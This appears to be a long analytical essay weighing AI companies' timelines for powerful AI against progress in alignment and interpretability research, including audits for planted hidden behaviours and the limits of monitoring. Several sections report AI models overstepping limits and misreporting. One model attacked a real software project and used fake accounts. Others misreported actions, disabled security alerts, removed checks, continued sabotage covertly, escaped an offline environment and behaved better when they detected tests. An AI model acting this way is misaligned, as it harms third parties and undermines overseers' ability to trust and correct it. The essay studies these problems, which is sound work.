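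Strictly, the question is when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so a panellist who expects colleagues to be stubborn should give a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute previously revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it had framed a question of this kind.

The figure for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, is less reliable. It comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, and the reader didn't say which of Metaculus's AGI questions it referred to. The figure may also be out of date, because the comment was posted on 4 September, four days before the Navier–Stokes proof and two months before METR's report.

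The outsiders with the earliest dates have changed them repeatedly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked a group of public forecasters and found that only Todd moved his date earlier in 2025. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed a date moved it earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that period (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and by August it was November 2027.

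Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, changed his forecast more. His milestone here is the superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could keep only one or the other. In 2025 a typical run of his model put this in March 2032. Mowshowitz records in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median was about 2030 before METR's November report and 2027 after it. Amodei's window moved much less over the same period.

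Forecasters should change their estimates, even by a lot, when they learn something important, and LEAP's members may have changed theirs too little. Between the summer of 2025 and the following spring, 74% of those who answered twice changed their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by no more than one point on a ten-point scale. But Lifland's date moved by about three years in less than three months, mostly because of one report, so another surprising report could presumably move it back.

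Mowshowitz thinks the new dates are a bit too early, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that forecasters should have revised their dates months sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying openly that their research was speeding up.

The AI Futures Project took its new dates largely from METR's report, so its agreement with Amodei is weaker support for his timeline than if it had reached the same dates from separate evidence. METR's researchers could study Anthropic only because the company let them in, and the redactions make their conclusions hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much" to be convincing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and expects very fast progress, agreed that the debate urgently needs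 more and better evidence.

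## How much alignment progress do the executives' plans need, and by when?

If powerful AI arrives when Amodei expects, the companies have a year or two left to learn how to control it. Both his and Altman's plans for a good outcome depend on alignment research that was unfinished when they wrote. Their essays give fewer dates for that research than for the AI itself. A few dates do exist, including some set by their companies.

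| Who set it | Alignment goal | Published | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 |
| Amodei | A reliable "MRI for AI" | April 2025 | April 2030 to April 2035 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" | April 2025 | "By 2027" |
| Altman | "Solve the alignment problem" | June 2025 | No date |
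| Amodei | Claude almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution | January 2026 | End of 2026 |

### What an "MRI for AI" would have to do

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argued that developers need to see inside their models because they train them instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training produces billions of numbers, and developers mostly can't explain how they work. If a model had learned to deceive people, he argued, talking to it would be an unreliable way to find out, like asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

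He therefore wants something like an MRI scan for an AI model, which would very probably find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that let users get past its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems they found, and scan it again.

This is harder because, according to a footnote, developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan's results, since the model might learn to pass the scan while keeping the problems it is meant to detect. Even rescanning too often while choosing among fixes would gradually make the scan less reliable, because developers could end up choosing fixes that improve only its results.

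Interpretability was a long way from this in April 2025. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so by his estimate researchers had found at most about 3%. They had also traced a few circuits, the chains of features that carry out a piece of reasoning, and expected to find millions. A useful scan may not need all of these features and circuits, but researchers can't know in advance which of the missing ones matter.

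Even so, Amodei wrote that on the current trajectory he would "bet strongly" on a reliable MRI within 5–10 years.

### Would the scan arrive before the AI?

Five to ten years from April 2025 is April 2030 to April 2035. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates it might arrive years before the tool for checking it. He acknowledged this and described a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

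His main proposal for gaining time was to keep advanced chips out of China. He thought well-enforced export controls could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability more solid before going on to truly powerful AI. The table assumes they get a two-year lead and use all of it to wait for the MRI.

| Powerful AI would arrive in | MRI late by, if ready April 2030 | Still late after a two-year wait | MRI late by, if ready April 2035 | Still late after a two-year wait |
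|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 2 years 10 months | 10 months | 7 years 10 months | 5 years 10 months |
| December 2027 | 2 years 4 months | 4 months | 7 years 4 months | 5 years 4 months |
| June 2028 | 1 year 10 months | Not late, with 2 months to spare | 6 years 10 months | 4 years 10 months |

The December row uses the end of the period Amodei named in April 2025, and the other two use the range implied by his June 2026 essay. The plan works only in the bottom row, and only if the MRI takes the shortest time he predicted. If it takes seven and a half years, the middle of his range, it will be ready in October 2032. Even if powerful AI came as late as June 2028, a two-year wait would end more than two years before the MRI was ready.

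Even in the best case, with a one-year lead, powerful AI would have to arrive no earlier than April 2029 for the MRI to be ready in time. Amodei's February 2026 hunch gave even odds that it would arrive within a period that ends before then. He also wrote of using only "a portion" of the lead, since using all of it would let China catch up. These calculations are more exact than the phrases they are based on, so a shortfall of four months is not a concern, but a shortfall of several years is harder to dismiss as imprecision.

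Meeting Anthropic's goal, which is much earlier than Amodei's bet, would close the gap. The company wanted interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That deadline is less than a month away if it means before 2027 begins. If it means before the year ends, interpretability could still be ready in time for powerful AI that December.

The goal is also easier to reach than a full MRI, because detecting "most" problems could still leave many undetected. Suppose a scan catches 80% of problems, and a model has five unrelated flaws. The chance of catching all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the model would pass with at least one undetected flaw about two times out of three. Amodei's 5–10 years is probably a better guide to what he expected, because a company goal isn't a forecast.

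### Who would spend the lead?

The buffer first requires a lead. Lockwood disputes Amodei's claim that blocking chip sales is extremely effective, and cites DeepSeek as proof that clever methods can make up for weaker hardware. But he finds Amodei's argument about timing persuasive. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. If so, export controls would matter most when the plan needs them. They still would not guarantee a lead in AI models, because a rival could steal a model or build a good one with fewer chips.

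Competition among American companies is a bigger obstacle. They share any lead over China, and if Anthropic paused for a year, OpenAI could carry on. In a footnote to the April 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he was "quite skeptical" that even companies in democratic countries could slow down to address risk, and compared trying to do so to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence.

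This makes the plan partly circular. The companies need a delay because interpretability isn't ready, but they will probably agree to one only if researchers use it to find something alarming. The plan isn't fully circular, because finding one clear case of a model plotting against its developers should be easier than showing that a model has no such tendency. Interpretability could therefore justify a pause years before it could show that a model is safe. But if researchers found nothing, they wouldn't know whether the model was safe or their tools were too weak, and by Amodei's account the companies would keep going.

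By 2026 Dario Amodei was relying on government to manage the race between AI companies in democracies. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he proposed handling it through industry standards and regulation. He also called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, so he hoped for at most a slight slowdown.

### What Amodei added in 2026

In the January 2026 essay, Amodei puts less weight on interpretability alone. He also wants companies to shape a model's character in training, monitor models in use and publish the problems they find. He wants laws that require every leading developer to disclose its safety practices.

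Anthropic trains Claude's character using a constitution, a document that sets out values and the reasons for them. Amodei thought it feasible in 2026 to train Claude so that it "almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution". He didn't give a rate. If the 50 million AI geniuses he imagined each made 100 decisions a day, and one decision in a million went against the constitution, there would be 5,000 breaches a day. Most would presumably be trivial, but a rate that is excellent for a chatbot may be far too high for systems that run laboratories or power grids.

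Anthropic would also have to notice the breaches. Amodei acknowledged in the essay that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. He therefore still wants interpretability as an independent check on whether the training has worked.

In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei went beyond disclosure and proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, as aviation regulators test aircraft. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could then block or reverse a model's release if the risks were unacceptable.

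He gave no date for any of this, but he wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in that time. If Congress took two years to pass his proposal, it would become law in June 2028, at the end of the period in which his essay expects powerful AI. A third year would probably make it too late for the first such system.

The proposal also focuses on release. A company could use powerful AI internally to build its successor without selling it to anyone, and a power to block deployment might not prevent that. Amodei includes automated research among the things to test for, but the government's remedy in the essay is still to keep the model off the market.

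An inspector can't certify that a model won't escape control without a reliable way to tell, which the MRI was supposed to provide. In April 2025 Amodei argued against making such scans compulsory, because the field was too immature for anyone to know what a law should require. Tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons are easier to get right, since they mainly measure what a model can do, while a test for loss of control also has to establish what the model would do when nobody is checking.

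### Altman's two steps

Altman's plan in *The Gentle Singularity* is much shorter. He wants to solve the alignment problem first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. In the same essay, he predicted when several capabilities would arrive, but he gave no date for solving alignment and didn't describe how to do it.

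His other predictions together put superintelligence between early 2030 and late 2035, which implies a rough deadline. Amodei gave nearly the same period for a reliable MRI. If both men are right, the MRI might be ready before superintelligence, but probably not before powerful AI.

An MRI wouldn't be enough for Altman's first step, however. He defines it as being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI acts towards what people collectively want over the long term. A perfect scan could show that a model was pursuing the wrong goal without showing how to give it the right one. People would also have to agree on what they collectively want, which Altman leaves to a conversation he hopes the world will start soon.

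Mowshowitz summarised the plan as "Solve Alignment" and complained that this named the problem without saying how to deal with it. He also thought the two steps conflicted. If everyone has a superintelligence and wide freedom to use it, some people will ask for things that others don't want, and an AI that serves what humanity collectively wants will have to refuse those requests. Altman's answer is that society would set broad bounds and users would be free within them. That could work, but most of the hard cases would depend on the bounds, and he didn't say who in society would set them.

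Altman's example of misalignment, the social media feed that keeps people scrolling, also drew criticism. Eli Lifland was more worried that developers wouldn't be able to align superintelligence with any goal. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, replied that Altman had chosen a reasonable target but was "wildly optimistic" about reaching it. Lifland's worry is more basic, because a developer who had lost control of a superintelligence couldn't change it the way companies can change their feeds whenever they want.

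Altman's plan also left unclear what had to wait for alignment. Fiona Jackson, in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, noted that Altman might or might not think companies must deal with the safety problems before pursuing superintelligence. Read literally, the plan puts alignment before wide distribution, which would allow a company to build superintelligence first and align it afterwards. Altman and Brockman's November 2026 essay largely removes the ambiguity by making adequate safeguards a condition of each further step, so superintelligence has to wait if alignment research runs late. This condition will help only if the companies keep to it when a rival is close behind.

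### OpenAI's four-year target

OpenAI did once set a deadline, on 5 July 2023, when it gave itself four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a new team for this, led by Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, and promised 20% of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI believed that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade, so a solution in July 2027 might have left two or three years to spare. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and warned that success wasn't guaranteed.

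The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* reports that the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human-level ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to run it and align more capable systems step by step. People would only have to align and check a system about as capable as themselves, which is far easier than checking a superintelligence directly. But any mistake at that stage could carry over into everything the automated researcher did afterwards.

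The computing pledge was generous in 2023, but it covered a share of a fixed amount. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of today's total is about 2% of the total two years later. The team would have needed new commitments to keep its share as OpenAI grew.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year timeline, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Alignment work continued elsewhere in the company, but Altman has not set a new date for solving the problem in his essays since then.

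In 2023 OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment by July 2027. It now aims to have a more general automated AI researcher, which could work on alignment as well as on making models more capable, by March 2028. That is eight months after the original deadline for solving those problems.

### Could AI speed up alignment research too?

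The timetable assumes that interpretability continues at its April 2025 pace. That may be too pessimistic, because Amodei made his bet "on its current trajectory", and AI has since become much more useful to researchers. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason. AI may therefore also speed up the search for features and circuits.

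If both kinds of research sped up equally, the gap would narrow, but powerful AI would still arrive before the interpretability MRI. Counting from early December 2026, powerful AI would arrive in about 13 months, at the end of 2027, and the MRI in about 41, in April 2030. If AI doubled the pace of both kinds of research from now on, those times would fall to 6½ and 20½ months. The gap would shrink from 28 months to 14, which fits inside a two-year lead. For both to arrive at the end of 2027, interpretability research would have to go about three times as fast while capabilities research stayed at its current pace.

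A lead might also provide less time by then. If China's developers had AI that doubled their speed, they would make two years of progress in one.

Whether AI helps alignment more than other research depends on how much alignment work it can check. Parts of interpretability look checkable. Anthropic already uses AI to label features, and researchers can test a label by strengthening the feature and watching what changes. When they strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But nobody has a set of correct answers for checking whether a model is honest, and AI's strength at checkable problems helps capabilities research more than the hardest parts of alignment.

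Another problem is that a misaligned model that helped design its own scan could leave a gap in it. Researchers can reduce this risk by having several systems check one another's work, or by using weaker models that they understand better, though weaker models do less of the research.

Amodei answers the shortfall by arguing that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter". Each advance lets developers find more problems, so a half-finished tool in 2027 is much better than none. An Anthropic experiment gave him some evidence for this. One group deliberately put a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several others tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

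This is a good reason to keep working even if the MRI will be late, but a weaker reason to go ahead without one, because the groups knew that someone had planted a flaw, whereas a developer checking a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. A partial tool could also make developers overconfident, as Mowshowitz warned when discussing the January 2026 essay. He called interpretability useful but warned that it might stop working.

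### Do short timelines call for stronger action?

Several critics of *The Adolescence of Technology* thought Amodei's remedies were much too weak for the danger he described. Mowshowitz said of them, "What he thinks can be done is not going to get it done," and faulted Amodei for not making stronger calls to action. He said he broadly agreed with Kokotajlo, Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong.

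Mowshowitz expected powerful AI later than Amodei did, so his criticism didn't depend on shorter timelines. Someone who accepts Amodei's dates has even more reason to want strong measures, because those dates leave less time to correct a mistake.

Greenblatt objects, and Mowshowitz agrees, that the essay mostly treats a country of geniuses as the end point. Such a system would be very good at AI research, so it might soon produce something far more capable. If that happened within months, a scan that worked on the first powerful AI might fail on its successor, and alignment researchers would face a new deadline almost immediately. The timetable would then be too generous, because it ends once there is an MRI for powerful AI.

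Amodei had anticipated some of this criticism. He wrote that calls for extreme action without enough evidence lead to a backlash, and that regulations often backfire, especially when technology is changing quickly. He wanted limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones. He saw "a decent chance" that "much more significant action" would eventually be warranted.

That approach works if there is enough time between the evidence and the danger. There may not be enough, since powerful AI is possibly one to two years away and legislation takes several years. Amodei partly conceded this in June, when he wrote that the risks were now clearly here and that early government action was at least a year behind AI's progress. He did respond to evidence, moving in five months from proposing disclosure laws to proposing compulsory testing, but passing a law takes much longer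 than changing a proposal. He still did not call for anything stronger, though he thought the most powerful systems might relatively soon need controls more like those on nuclear materials.

Mowshowitz noted that the January essay doesn't discuss building the capacity to slow down if that became necessary. He suspected that Amodei felt he couldn't raise it in public. Governments could prepare for a slowdown without deciding to have one, for example by tracking large collections of chips or working out how rival countries could verify a pause. This would cost far less than a pause, and nobody would have to accept a high estimate of the risk first. It would also address the largest gap in Amodei's plan, which relies on using a lead to slow down but gives nobody the means to make every company slow down at once.

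## Is alignment research keeping to that timetable?

Alignment research is probably behind schedule. The nearest dated target is Amodei's goal for Anthropic to have interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic has almost certainly missed it if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and still has a long way to go if it means the end. In the most thorough published test, looking inside models added little to what an investigator could learn from the outside.

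Alignment research has still made progress. In April 2025 Amodei could describe only early experiments in using interpretability to find flaws in models, but Anthropic now uses it to check new models before release and to investigate incidents. However, a model can behave well without anyone being able to verify it, and a check that works on today's models may fail on powerful AI.

### The retreat from mapping whole models

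Amodei's bet on an MRI for AI relied mostly on one line of research, the effort to find a model's features and trace the circuits that connect them. That research was already in trouble when he wrote. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts the history. In 2024 and 2025, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and features proved much vaguer than they first seemed. One that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

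Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed course first. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by team leader Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, announced that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring whether its methods helped.

Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand fully how models work, has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That window runs from June 2027 to June 2028, the same period Amodei's latest essay implies for powerful AI. Lindsey doesn't give this as the reason, but a team that took those dates seriously would have little reason to pursue a project that wouldn't be useful until 2032.

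The change makes Amodei's estimate of 5–10 years less reliable, because he was extrapolating from a research programme that neither team now puts first. It may make the 2027 target easier to meet, since that target doesn't require a complete map of the model.

### What the new tools can do

The most promising new tool translates a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it passes from one layer to the next, into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild them.

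Anthropic used this tool, called an NLA, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes one test in which the model learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The NLA detected this kind of awareness at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in most of them the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned it.

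This is the best example so far of interpretability finding something before a model's release that people reading the model's words would have missed. But training rewards a description for helping the second copy, which doesn't guarantee that the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to corroborate their findings. Because it still needs this corroboration, the tool is useful for raising suspicions but isn't yet a reliable scan.

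Researchers have also used interpretability to explain how a flaw spreads. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the trained model suggested robbing a bank. The researchers found an internal pattern that was more active in models with this problem, and they could make a model behave better or worse by weakening or strengthening it. Developers might use the pattern as an early warning during training, though only for the kind of misbehaviour it tracks.

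In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a developer who checked only with an exam would see the model fail and might conclude that the knowledge was gone. Shone and Dunlap also used single neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than an ordinary classifier trained on labelled examples.

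Much of this work is open to people outside the companies. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved a tool that shows which concepts a model is representing partway through its reasoning, partly by using a technique that other researchers had posted on LessWrong. They released their code, but the Anthropic team asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

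### Finding a flaw that someone planted

Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, so researchers can't calculate what share of them a tool detects. Instead, they plant a flaw and ask an investigator to find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of this kind in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations that showed it, and the other half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, one of which produced more secretive models than the other.

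The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and Sheshadri and colleagues usually gave it one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools.

| Extra tool | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
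|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must use for its answer | No | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Strengthening an internal pattern associated with honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

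The three best tools all work by taking the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to withhold information. None of them examines the model's internals. A second AI writes a wide range of prompts for these tools. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

Interpretability tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. The average success rate on those models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. With the more secretive models, tools that had helped elsewhere often made the investigator worse. Sparse autoencoders, the technique Anthropic used to find the 30 million features Amodei mentions in his essay, helped little with any type of model.

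The investigator was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could turn up good evidence and still not help, because the agent used it too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. A stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might do better. On the other hand, the scoring was generous, since an investigator succeeded even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A developer with ten suspicions about a real model has no answer key to show which one is correct.

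Two later tests were more favourable to interpretability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish, and the agents with NLAs outperformed the comparison agents. They could succeed even without seeing the data that caused the misalignment, which is encouraging because developers often won't know which data caused a problem. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after additional training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Their method requires a clean earlier version of the model, so it wouldn't reveal a flaw present from the start.

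A 58% success rate is literally "most", as Anthropic's target requires, but it is far from reliable, and the investigator achieved it without interpretability. The NLA results are a good reason to expect improvement in 2027. Repeating the 56-model test with NLAs and a stronger investigator would show how large that improvement is.

### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

Nanda doubted that interpretability would ever become reliable enough for the most advanced systems. He gave his reasons in 2025, in reply to the debate that followed Amodei's essay, and said he had once believed the opposite.

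The case for interpretability is that a deceptive AI should find it much harder to fake its internal workings than its answers. Nanda accepted that tests of behaviour have deep flaws but thought interpretability had flaws just as deep:

- The tools miss things, and researchers have no answer key to tell them how much.
- Alongside some tidy structure, models seem to contain a great many messy, half-learned habits that are hard to describe.
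- Nobody knows whether a developer would have to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% to rule out deception.
- A capable AI might learn to arrange its computations in ways that the tools can't read.

He tentatively suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He didn't expect current approaches to reach that level for superintelligence, whether they looked inside the model or only tested it from outside.

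Nanda still wanted more interpretability research, as one safeguard among several. If each safeguard caught 70% of dangerous behaviour and they failed independently, two would catch 91% and six would catch more than 99.9%. Simple interpretability tools also use little enough compute to run all the time, so they can flag suspicious activity for a slower check that uses more compute.

This arithmetic is the strongest reply to his own pessimism, but it assumes the safeguards fail independently. A model that recognises a test might behave well in it, write innocent reasoning and satisfy an AI reviewer, all for the same reason. The three safeguards would then fail together and give little more protection than one. Interpretability is valuable mainly because it may fail for different reasons, as the audit of Opus 4.6 suggests.

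Nanda and Amodei disagree less than this suggests. Nanda acknowledged that Amodei hadn't called interpretability the only path, and by January 2026 Amodei's plan had several layers. They differ mainly on how reliable the result can be. Amodei expects a scan that developers can trust, while Nanda expects a collection of imperfect checks that together reduce risk.

### Are models better behaved?

The worst publicly documented misbehaviour of 2026 came from one of the year's strongest models. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measured the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real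 people and organisations. In the most serious case, AISI (2026) reports, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed and did no harm.

Researchers then replayed the episode from a point shortly before the attack. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

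Confusion about what was real doesn't fully explain this. AISI edited the model's notes to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the attack rate didn't fall. When researchers asked, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked anyway. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the model mistook real targets for simulated ones, but never the reverse. A merely confused model should have made both mistakes. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and found more of it in Mythos 5 than in less capable Claude models.

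Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is the best evidence that behaviour is improving. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested.

At OpenAI the trend reversed for a while. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the October release of its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did badly in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says that GPT-6.1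 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported its actions, and it went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. The same persistence seems to have played a part in the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model turned to a real target after its first attempts failed. Companies have strong commercial reasons to train for persistence, and powerful AI needs a lot of it to work alone for weeks. If persistence usually comes with overreach, models will overreach more unless developers keep finding ways to train one without the other.

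The cancelled release is also evidence that alignment tests can change what a company does. OpenAI gave up a flagship autumn product because of the results and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

### Can developers verify good behaviour?

AISI describes alignment tests as "still nascent", and their results are harder to interpret when models can detect that they are being tested. The Decoder describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which researchers edited the models' written reasoning. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when they added such remarks. Models may therefore score well partly because they behave better when they detect a test.

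More recent evidence is less worrying. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. That is what developers most need to know when choosing between two versions of a model, but it doesn't tell them how often the better version will do something dangerous.

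OpenAI also looks for problems in its own daily use of AI, where models' awareness of tests matters less. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. A test designer would probably not think of that case. But daily use reveals a rare problem only after it has happened, and only if monitoring detects it.

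Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how easily monitoring can miss one. In July the company scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It was in a set of records that the scan had overlooked and that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's subsequent search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but the company had taken about seven months to learn of the January incident in its own tests.

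Developers can therefore measure quite well how often a model shows a known kind of misbehaviour in a known setting, and compare that rate with earlier models'. They can sometimes see from a model's activations that it has recognised a test. But they can't yet verify that a model has no serious problem they haven't thought of, which is what Amodei wanted the MRI for.

### Is AI speeding up alignment research?

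The executives' plans assume that AI will help with alignment as well as capabilities, and it already does some alignment work. In Anthropic's larger search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million records that a simpler scan had picked out. At five minutes per record, one person would need nearly 400 years of full-time work to do the same. OpenAI gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

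These gains in scale don't show how much faster alignment research is going. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but there seems to be no comparable measurement for alignment. If AI doubled the pace of capabilities research from now on and did nothing for interpretability, the shortest gap between powerful AI at the end of 2027 and the MRI would grow from 28 months to about 34.

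The 56-model test gives the best measured results on AI as an alignment researcher, and they are mixed. An AI investigator could run hundreds of audits without human help, more than a human team would have had time for, but its judgement limited what it got out of the tools. That fits METR's finding that models are much weaker at work that requires judgement than at work a program can score.

Developers also have to trust the AI that does the research. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview almost never refused to help with safety research, an improvement over earlier models. It also placed models partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun, to test whether they would continue it. AISI reports that Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6, and frequently tried to disguise what it was doing. Mythos Preview would therefore be a more capable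 but less trustworthy assistant for alignment work than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 never actively continued the sabotage.

Using Claude to check Claude has a related weakness. In its report on the earlier incidents, Anthropic named biased reasoning as one of two recurring problems in the models' behaviour. A reviewer with the same bias might accept the same faulty reasoning. Anthropic reduced this risk by agreeing to let METR investigate the incidents independently, with access to its records and staff.

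### Would the methods work on powerful AI?

Some of today's methods are already becoming less effective as models improve. The easiest way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before answering or acting. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, developers will depend more on tools that read activations directly, which are less mature.

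Realistic tests are also becoming harder to build. OpenAI writes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would be smarter than nearly everyone designing the tests.

Speed is another difficulty. In September an OpenAI research model got onto the internet from a training environment that the company meant to keep offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That may be fast enough for current models. In two and a half hours, a copy of powerful AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed could do 25 to 250 hours of human work, and there could be millions of copies.

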